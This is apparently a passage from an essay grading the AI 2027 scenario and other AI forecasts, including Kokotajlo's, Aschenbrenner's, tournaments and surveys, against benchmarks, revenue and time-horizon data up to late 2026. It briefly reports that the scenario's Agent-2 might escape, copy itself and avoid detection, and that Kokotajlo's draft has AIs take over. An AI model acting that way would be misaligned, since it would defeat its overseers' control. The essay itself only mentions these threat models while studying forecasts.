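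The difference comes mostly from compute, which accounts for seven of the 15 predictions. If those seven were exactly on pace (100%), the other eight must have averaged 53% for the overall mean to be 75%. If compute is instead one of five equally weighted categories and the other four average 53%, the overall mean falls to about 62%.

The group prefers the lower figure because it is mainly uncertain about what AIs will be able to do with a given amount of compute, and it can measure their abilities directly. This is a good reason, since a datacenter opening on time is only weak evidence that the AIs it runs will be able to do a researcher's job.

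Time horizons have two ratios because the group's published graph of how they would grow on the way to a superhuman coder in March 2027 contained an error. Real horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the group's April 2025 model that reached a superhuman coder on the same date. If time horizons are one of five equally weighted categories, the choice of curve changes the overall pace by about eight percentage points.

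The correct model's path better reflects what the group's assumptions implied, so 1.04 is the right figure for grading the group's reasoning. But readers in 2025 saw the published graph, and anyone who relied on it expected faster growth than occurred, so 0.66 is the right figure for grading what the group told the public.

### What the ratios imply for takeoff dates

If the pace ratio stayed constant, each date in the scenario could be converted into a real-world date. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives at the beginning of March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 23/0.65, or about 35 months, and arrive in March 2028. The table shows the same conversion for superintelligence, using the end of December 2027 as its arrival date in the scenario.

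| Pace ratio | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | July 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| 75% | October 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | July 2027 | July 2028 |

The AI Futures Project estimated that, at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. This range begins before the table's date for the coder because the group treats the takeoff as filling all of 2027 in the scenario. The group also expects training compute and research staff to grow more slowly in future. When it adjusted for that slowdown, its model put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

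These calculations assume that the past ratio will continue. If the pace instead rose from 65% to 90% at the start of 2026 and stayed there, the coder would arrive in August 2027 and superintelligence in July 2028, respectively 7 and 11 months sooner than in the 65% row.

The dates for superintelligence are also less certain than those for the coder. Stretching the whole timeline by the same factor lengthens the takeoff from ten months to 15, but the takeoff's length depends on how much AIs can speed up research once they have automated coding. SWE-bench scores and revenue in 2025 are poor evidence about that.

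Most of the authors thought in 2025 that the scenario was faster than their median forecast, so a ratio well below 1 doesn't necessarily mean they were surprised. Someone whose median for a superhuman coder was March 2028, a year later than in the scenario, should have expected progress at 23/35, or 66%, of the scenario's pace. The February result almost exactly matched that, though it is weak evidence about how the rest of the scenario will go.

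### Events without numbers

The AI Futures Project checked the scenario's non-numerical predictions for 2025 passage by passage. The scenario predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito, but that few people would use them. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip, and the product struggled to find users. Specialized coding agents did much better, as the scenario predicted. By September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in over $500 million a year, and use had grown more than tenfold in three months. The group thinks coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than it predicted.

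Some of the correct predictions were easy. The scenario has OpenBrain training its model to follow a written document of goals and rules, which AI companies were already doing when the scenario came out. The group admits this. A correct statement about the present helps make a story believable, but it shouldn't count for much in grading predictions.

Other successes are debatable. The group says that biological weapons capabilities are on track because OpenAI and Anthropic now apply stricter safeguards to their models. A reader objected that Anthropic had only said it could not rule out the need for these safeguards. The reader added that the underlying studies mostly tested whether AI helps novices, with much less evidence that it could help them enough to build a weapon. The companies' decisions show that they could no longer confidently dismiss the danger, which is weaker than the story's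 claim that Agent-1 could offer terrorists substantial help.

*AI 2027* was most clearly wrong about the gap between companies. It has OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind, but the group estimated the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. One reader doubted that any company was in the lead overall, since different companies were ahead in different areas. The size of the lead matters to the "slowdown" ending because a company that is two months ahead has much less time to work on safety without losing its lead than one that is nine months ahead.

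The story also implies that OpenBrain keeps its best model to itself for some time. Readers pointed out that companies in 2025 seemed to release their best coding agents within about a month. The AI Futures Project agreed and said it had forgotten to mention this in its grading. A short delay before release makes a secret takeoff less likely, because outsiders can see roughly what the companies have.

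That gap seems to have grown again in 2026. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organizations, so they could find and fix flaws in their software. FutureSearch compares this to January 2027 in the story, when OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 internal and limits knowledge of it to a small group. The comparison is only partly right, because Anthropic announced its model and published an account of its capabilities.

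### Outside gradings

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an early outside check, assessed the scenario more favorably than its authors did in their own grading. It concluded in October that the predictions for August were "late by weeks, not months". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified at the end of September, three points below the prediction. But the model reached that score by using extra computation to make several attempts at each problem in parallel, while the 74.5% in the authors' grading was for a single attempt.

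Commenters disagreed about whether parallel attempts should count, and about the starting point. One noted that the highest score on the benchmark's website when *AI 2027* came out was 65.4%, not 72%. From that starting point, a score of 74.5% is a gain of 9.1 points out of a predicted 19.6, a ratio of 0.46, which is more than twice the 0.19 from the authors' figures. A lower starting point increases both the predicted gain and the gain credited to real models.

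OSWorld, the test of basic computer use, leaves even more room for argument. *AI 2027* predicted a rise from 38% to 65%, or 27 points in about five months. Six months after publication, there were at least three scores a grader could use:

- The best result on the original test was about 56%, according to one commenter. That is 18 points in six months, for a ratio of about 0.54.
- Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% on a revised version of the test, for a ratio of about 0.74.
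- A system that used GPT-5 and chose the best of ten attempts scored 70% on the revised version, for a ratio of about 1.

The revised test fixed bugs in the original, but it raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rose from 28% to 36%, while OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%. It is therefore hard to say whether the revised test is easier, and a grader who wants a good or a bad result can reasonably argue for it.

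Participants in this discussion used "slower" to mean either more time per prediction or less progress per month. The essay's author argued that if a four-month prediction took five months, progress was 25% slower, and the events of January 2027 would move to June. That is a pace ratio of 0.8, while 25% less progress per month would be a ratio of 0.75. Another commenter used "33% slower" to mean a third less progress per month, a ratio of 0.67. A prediction that takes 33% longer has a ratio of 0.75.

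In April 2026, an independent tracker of 53 predictions from the scenario rated 14 as confirmed, three as ahead and ten as on track, which together make up 51% of the total. It rated four as behind, 13 as emerging and nine as not yet testable. Leaving out the last two groups raises the share to 27 out of 31, or 87%, but the evidence for the omitted predictions is still weak, and they could easily turn out worse.

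The tracker's main conclusion is that predictions about risks and politics are coming true sooner than those about capabilities. It puts Mythos about a year ahead of schedule because it compares the model with Agent-2, which the scenario places in early 2027. FutureSearch compares Mythos's hacking skills with those of Agent-1 in late 2025, which would make it a few months late. FutureSearch also says that Mythos hasn't reached the level of Agent-2, which might be able to escape, copy itself and avoid detection. Finding thousands of security flaws is impressive, but it doesn't show that an AI can survive on its own. This weakens the claim that dangerous abilities are arriving early.

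FutureSearch also notes that China plays a major role in *AI 2027*, but little of that role had become visible a year after publication. The group takes this as evidence against a major Chinese role in what happens next. This evidence is only modest, because some of the events in the story, such as espionage, would be secret.

None of these checks is entirely independent. FutureSearch's forecasters contributed to the scenario's timelines supplement, and the tracker uses the AI Futures Project's grading as one of its reference points. AI 2027 also became well known, so people are more likely to notice events that resemble it than events it left out.

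The problem is worse when authors grade themselves. They know which details they meant seriously, but they also interpret their vague sentences after they know what happened. The scenario says that coding agents take instructions through Slack or Teams. The AI Futures Project found that few people used them this way, but counted the prediction as correct in spirit because the agents had become more autonomous. The scenario also predicted that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The group called this only a potential counterexample, because the prediction's footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompted, and Grok's behaviour was only partly prompted.

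The group seems to have graded its quantitative predictions fairly strictly. It used the averaging method that gave the lower result, measured research speedup from its original, mistaken estimate, and published a spreadsheet that critics can check. These grades are more trustworthy than its claim that most other predictions were on pace. A grader with no stake in the result might have given the same events a noticeably lower score.

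Even strict grading of the predictions for 2025 gives limited evidence about the later takeoff. One sceptic, commenting on *Checking in on AI-2027*, wrote that their technical expectations differ significantly from the scenario only from 2027, when its AIs no longer need humans to carry out AI research. For readers with this view, accurate predictions about 2025 are no reason to believe in the takeoff, because a slower scenario would have included nearly the same predictions.

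### Ahead and behind in late 2026

The predictions for 2026 can't be fully graded until the end of the year, but the AI Futures Project listed the main ones in February. AI 2027 predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will make software research 1.9 times as fast, and the leading company will have $55 billion in annualized revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion.

The prediction for time horizons will be difficult to grade because two paths that could serve as the standard differ by a factor of about 17. On a typical path from the original model, AIs can complete coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks, with 80% reliability, by the end of the year. The group also used its newer model to construct a path that matches the story's speed, and on that path the tasks take a person about a year. A horizon of three months would be well ahead of the first path and well behind the second.

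Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AIs doing real work are far from either path. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their AIs perform on internal tasks. At 80% success, the time horizon in *AI 2027* is 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 114 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months, a 111-fold gap equals more than two years of progress.

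This is the best evidence that reality is behind the scenario on something that matters, but it can't be converted directly into a pace ratio. The scenario's horizons are for tasks like METR's, which are clearly defined and easy to check, while work inside a company is messier. If the internal horizon had always been 111 times shorter but grew just as fast, the pace would be 1. Naam reports that the gap grew between June and October, which is stronger evidence of a slower pace, though it covers only four months.

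Using an 80% success rate also makes the gap bigger. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, and their success rate fell only to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. If shorter tasks follow the same pattern, task length would have to be halved about three times, to around 20 minutes, for the success rate to reach 80%. An AI that finishes nearly half of all three-hour tasks can save a lot of work even though its 80% horizon is less than half an hour.

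On another measure, AI progress seems to be ahead of the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI was speeding up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which they put five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz also calls the result several months ahead.

The story's multipliers allow a rough check of the five-month claim. They measure software progress, so they should be compared with the figure of about 2.4, not 1.7. The story's multiplier is 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so it passes 2.4 around New Year. Anthropic was therefore about two months ahead of the story if we count from early November, when METR published its assessment, or four to five months ahead if we count from mid-August, when METR began the work. The claim of five months is at the upper end of what these figures support.

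METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration matters more than this difference. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, the low figure implies a software multiplier of about 1.5. AI 2027 reaches that level in early 2026, so Anthropic would be most of a year behind the scenario. The high figure implies a multiplier of 3.8, close to the scenario's 4 in March 2027, which would put Anthropic about four months ahead. Actual progress is probably ahead of the scenario on this measure, but it could easily be behind.

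The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz explains that with only public models, the data could reflect a single jump at Mythos, with progress otherwise unchanged. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised its estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made the single-jump explanation much harder to defend. The authors' February grading mostly covered public products, so part of the change since then comes from better access.

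AIs can be less capable than AI 2027 predicted and still speed up research more than it predicted, because the level of capability and the speed of progress are different things. If progress ran at 65% of the predicted pace for the last nine months of 2025, it would have ended the year about three months behind. If it then ran 20% faster than the scenario, it would still need about 16 months to catch up. Until then, reality would be behind the scenario on a benchmark but ahead on a measure of current speed.

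AIs might also speed up research more than their time horizons suggest. Researchers can divide a week-long project into pieces that an AI can finish in an hour, run many attempts at once, and discard the failures. If so, AI 2027 overestimated how capable AIs have to be before they make a big difference to research, and grading only their abilities would make the takeoff look further away than it is.

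Another possible explanation is that the measures come from different companies. The February grading took revenue and valuation from OpenAI and the best SWE-bench score from Anthropic, while the November comparison used Anthropic alone. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads on every measure at once. Choosing the best company for each measure creates a composite that is ahead of any real company.

A better test of AI 2027 should come in January 2027, when the scenario has AI making software progress 3 times as fast. If Anthropic is two months ahead of the scenario then, its multiplier should be about 4, the scenario's figure for March. If it is still five months ahead, its multiplier should be about 10, the figure for June. A multiplier still close to 2.4 would put the company behind schedule again.

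## The record of other scenarios and forecasters

Before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote another dated scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, which covers AI from 2022 to 2026. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote the events of 2022, took them as given, then wrote 2023, and so on. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly, and he challenged anyone who held this against him to produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that was more accurate. The period it covers is now almost over, so readers can check nearly all of it against what happened.

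### "What 2026 looks like"

The story's best prediction is about reasoning. In 2021, language models usually answered a question straight away. In the story's 2024, some AIs write a "stream of consciousness" instead, leaving notes for themselves at each step. By its 2025, companies care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before they answer. Real companies also trained models to write out a long chain of thought before answering. When OpenAI announced o3, one of these models, at the end of 2024, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, rose from 2% to 24%.

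Kokotajlo was too pessimistic about how soon models would be able to reason in written notes. In his story, the notes often turn into gibberish in 2024. He also expected the gains to come from "bureaucracies", programs that pass work between many calls to a model. The biggest gains instead came from training a single model to reason for longer.

| Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
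| AIs reason in writing in 2024 and run longer before answering in 2025 | Reasoning models took the lead from late 2024 | Right, but they worked better than he expected |
| The largest training run by 2024 takes about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | xAI's Grok-2, trained in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁵ | Roughly right |
| The US and China fight over chips with export controls by 2024 | The US restricted chip exports in late 2022 | Right, but too late |
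| AIs match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025 | They beat human players in late 2022 | Right, but too late |
| New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | None of the new factories could make the most advanced AI chips | Wrong |
| Kamala Harris wins the 2024 election | Donald Trump won | Wrong |
| AI propaganda helps divide the internet into separate political territories by 2026 | Nothing on that scale happened | Wrong |

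Scott Alexander, who later worked on *AI 2027*, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but then listed exceptions. Spicer's *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) is a more careful check, covering 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Spicer rated 19 as right, nine as ambiguous or partly right and seven as wrong. (These counts are sums of the yearly figures. The published totals for the last two groups are eight and six.) The share rated right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. Spicer found the technical predictions more accurate than those about society, and thought *What 2026 Looks Like* underestimated what AIs would be able to do.

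These grades are rough. Spicer spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, another co-author of *AI 2027*. Some of the predictions are also very vague, such as the one that hype "is building" in 2022. Spicer thought one of the story's worst errors was predicting that hype would fade in 2024 and growth in chatbot users would slow, but a commenter called the same passage "completely on the money". Neither can prove the other wrong without a number for hype or growth.

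Kokotajlo gave another example of this freedom in the comments on Spicer's post. In the story's 2026, Mormons have built a separate "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email and social network. He conceded that this "totally didn't happen", then suggested, at least half joking, that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Trump's launch of Truth Social might still move events in that direction.

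The story also stops just before its most controversial part. Kokotajlo later wrote that in 2021 his median forecast for powerful AI was around 2029, and that in his unfinished draft for 2027, AIs take over. He thought many readers who expected powerful AI to be at least 20 years away had found the published years believable. If so, the story's accuracy up to 2026 doesn't show whether he or those readers were right about what comes next.

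### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It is a 165-page essay rather than a story, but it has enough dates and numbers to be graded in the same way. Aschenbrenner expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow about 3.2-fold a year, for a combined tenfold annual increase in effective compute. He also expected gains from better ways of using models, such as letting them use tools. He argued that these trends made it plausible that AIs would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

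A year later, spending was on schedule, but the largest training clusters were behind. The essay's trend implied about $300 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2025, and four big technology companies planned to invest about $320 billion that year, mostly in datacenters. The trend also implied a single cluster of about 300,000 H100 chips by mid-2025, but the largest known clusters had between 100,000 and 150,000.

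*How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) reports a check of Aschenbrenner's essay closer to the two-year mark. Harris had Anthropic's Claude compare the essay with the evidence up to March, and had Google's Gemini criticize the result. Investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of Aschenbrenner's predictions, benchmark scores were about where he expected, and the government's response was behind. It was too early to judge his predictions of AGI by 2027 and a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

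Harris initially called revenue the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner's essay predicted an annualized $100 billion by mid-2026, and the highest figure in March was $60 billion. Harris softened the wording after a commenter replied that this was off by less than a factor of two with months to go. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July. The prediction came true almost exactly on time if it was about the whole industry, but if it required a single company to earn that much, it still hadn't come true in September, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion.

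Aschenbrenner's most important error was about open models. He expected them to fall behind as American companies guarded their discoveries, but in 2026 the best Chinese open models were only months behind the best closed ones. Much of his policy argument depends on this prediction. If rivals can get a similar AI a few months later, protecting a company's secrets delays them but doesn't create a lasting advantage. His defenders can reply that the best models are still closed, and that a few months could matter a lot during a fast takeoff.

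Readers also disagree about whether the arms race he predicted has begun. One commenter saw no evidence of it, and another pointed out that Chinese investment in AI is tiny next to America's. Claude replied by citing $2.5 billion worth of chip smuggling and the January 2026 conviction of a man who stole Google's chip secrets. Both sides could accept all of these facts and still disagree, because the essay's prediction has no agreed threshold for an arms race.

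### Tournaments and surveys

Other forecasters answered fixed questions with probabilities or numbers, which makes their forecasts easier to grade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events, often in geopolitics. The outcomes of 38 of the questions are known so far.

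Four of these were about AI: scores on a maths test, a general knowledge test and a reading test, and the date when AI would reach gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts had assigned a 24.6% probability to the outcomes that occurred, and superforecasters 9.7%. For the gold-medal performance in 2025, experts had assigned 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

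Four results are a small sample, and all four surprises had much the same cause, rapid progress in language models. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, which is the product of the experts' probabilities divided by the product of the superforecasters'. Counting them as one surprise of typical size reduces the ratio to about 3 to 1.

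Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that continued the existing trend. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster's forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the median expert's was 60 times. Accuracy on these questions had no clear relationship with people's estimates of the risk of human extinction, so the tournament results are little help in deciding whose estimates of that risk to trust.

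AI Digest's survey for 2025 drew on a very different sample. Most of the 421 people whose answers Epoch AI analysed came from AI Digest's AI newsletter and its followers on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. The table shows the pace ratio for their median forecasts, with revenue growth measured in doublings. The starting benchmark scores include those of o3, which OpenAI announced around the time of the survey.

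| Measure | Start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.52 |

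The average ratio for the five benchmarks is 1.15, so these forecasters slightly underestimated progress. They did worse on revenue, even though they were probably more bullish about AI than almost anyone. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but correcting it to $6.4 billion raises the ratio to 1.7, because actual revenue still grew nearly fivefold in a year. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

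The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Sarma and colleagues think questioning the same people repeatedly could show which of them respond best to new evidence, which is hard to learn from one-off surveys.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on the panel predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Measured in doublings, that was about 90% of the growth the experts had expected over eight months.

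The same experts still expected AGI fairly late. They gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists, with a median year of 2050 if that happens. Together, these imply a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and interpolating between their other dates puts the 50% mark in the late 2050s. Their definition is demanding, though, because the AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

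The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has the longest record of these. It has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The predictions are often about unusual events, such as a particular merger failing, so a score around 50% could be impressive. But the report chooses and grades its own predictions.

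Many of their failed predictions came true later. In 2018, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They graded this as a miss in 2019, but chips were central to American export controls by 2022. In 2023, they predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year. Somebody did, but only after the year had passed. These predictions were a good guide to where the field was heading, but were no use to anyone who had to act within a year.

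### Whether almost everyone was too slow

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, compared many of these groups in October 2026. He concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public most of all. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

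AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when an AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best AI reached 94% in September.

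Todd thinks he made two errors. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also forgot that benchmark scores tend to rise in an S-shaped curve. A jump from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so low scores can soon become high ones.

The timing of Todd's review favours his conclusion. If somebody predicts a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and an AI passes that in 2025, the forecast is already known to be too slow. A forecast that is too fast can't be proved wrong until its deadline. Forecasts that were too slow will therefore make up a larger share of the misses in an October review than in a January one. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may yet turn out too high. The timing can't explain misses as large as the one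 on FrontierMath, but it makes his claim that "almost everyone" was too slow less certain.

His verdict on company leaders is also generous. He says readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders predicted would happen in six months would take six to 18 months. At the slow end of that range, progress was only a third as fast as predicted.

A different choice of predictions gives the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 of the most publicized predictions about AI. Of the five with a final verdict in September, only the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The other four were too optimistic, including Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Highly publicized predictions are often extreme, so a list of them will make forecasters look too optimistic,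 while a list of benchmark forecasts from careful panels will make them look too cautious.

Even expert surveys haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Planned Obsolescence found that language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which checks a survey of 352 AI researchers from six years earlier, concludes that their forecasts for 32 milestones were "just right" on the whole.

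### Whether scenarios did better

*AI 2027* and the AI Digest survey both made predictions for 2025, some of which overlapped. Both were too high on SWE-bench Verified, and *AI 2027* was further off because it expected 85% by the middle of the year. On OSWorld, *AI 2027* expected progress too early, while the survey's prediction was too low. *AI 2027* was much more accurate on revenue. It predicted $18 billion for the leading company, which made about $20 billion, while the survey predicted a combined $16 billion for three companies that made $30.4 billion. But *AI 2027* came out in April and could draw on several more months of data.

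Overall, the survey seems to have been closer on the pace of AI capabilities. Its average ratio was 1.15, whereas the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. This doesn't clearly show that surveys are more accurate, because the two averages cover different measures and *AI 2027* depicts faster progress than its writers mostly expected. It is still a good reason to doubt that writing a scenario makes people more accurate.

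Scenario writers predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did, but probably more because of what they already believed about AI than because they wrote scenarios. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner already expected rapid progress. So did respondents to the AI Digest survey, who did well without writing scenarios. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than the others.

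The good record of scenarios also depends on which ones people remember. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for a workshop on such stories, and few people now discuss the others written there. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), a forecaster's review of their own little-known timeline, grades the first prediction "probably D". If 30 people publish scenarios and each scenario has an independent 10% chance of looking impressive by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, and people will share the one that looks impressive.

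Selection after the fact explains some of the praise for *What 2026 looks like*, but probably not all of Kokotajlo's and Aschenbrenner's success. Kokotajlo was already known for that 2021 story when he wrote *AI 2027*, so people paid attention to the second scenario before they knew how it would turn out. If he had merely been lucky the first time, the second should have done much worse. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, but it got the general direction right and still looks better than most forecasts by superforecasters. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* was also famous well before anyone could check it.

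Two writers are still a very small sample. Kokotajlo was lead author on *AI 2027*, so the three best-known scenarios don't come from three independent teams. The graders and forecasters also overlap. Lifland commented on Spicer's grades and on Epoch AI's analysis of the survey, which the AI Futures Project helped to write. Cotra came third in that survey, and Todd graded himself. These people may all be fair, but they share many assumptions about which predictions matter.

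The hit rates can't settle the question either. Spicer rated 19 of Kokotajlo's 35 predictions as fully right, or 54%, compared with 48% for the State of AI Report. With so few predictions, a gap of six percentage points could easily be chance. Reliably detecting even a difference between 50% and 60% would take nearly 400 independent predictions from each side. Predictions in the same scenario aren't independent, so the number needed would be higher. The two sets also differ in difficulty, because predicting a specific merger is much harder than predicting more hype.

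### What a fair comparison would need

To compare scenario writers with other forecasters fairly, someone would have to collect scenarios as they appear, including obscure ones, so that failures count as much as successes. Both groups would then answer the same questions on the same day. The comparison should also include a simple extrapolation of existing trends, since neither experts nor superforecasters beat it in the 2022 tournament.

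The questions need careful wording. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its report on its panel's first results after critics showed that it had misdescribed one question, according to a note on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The question in effect asked people to predict what others would conclude rather than give their own probability.

Scenario writers would also have to give probabilities with their stories, which forecasters often do badly. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers questions about AI and had them give ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and overlapped so little that at most half could be right. A scorer should therefore reward honest uncertainty as well as good central guesses.

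Asking forecasters for a range of dates would be better than asking whether something will happen by a deadline. A forecaster whose date for a billion-dollar training run was slightly too early would then score better than one who expected it in 2040. Graders who don't know who made each prediction should score them after all the deadlines have passed, so that fast forecasts have as much chance to fail as slow ones.

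The most useful questions are those on which scenario writers and sceptics disagree. Both could have predicted better chatbots by 2025, but they would give very different probabilities that AIs will replace an AI company's research staff by the end of 2027, or that superintelligence will follow within a year.
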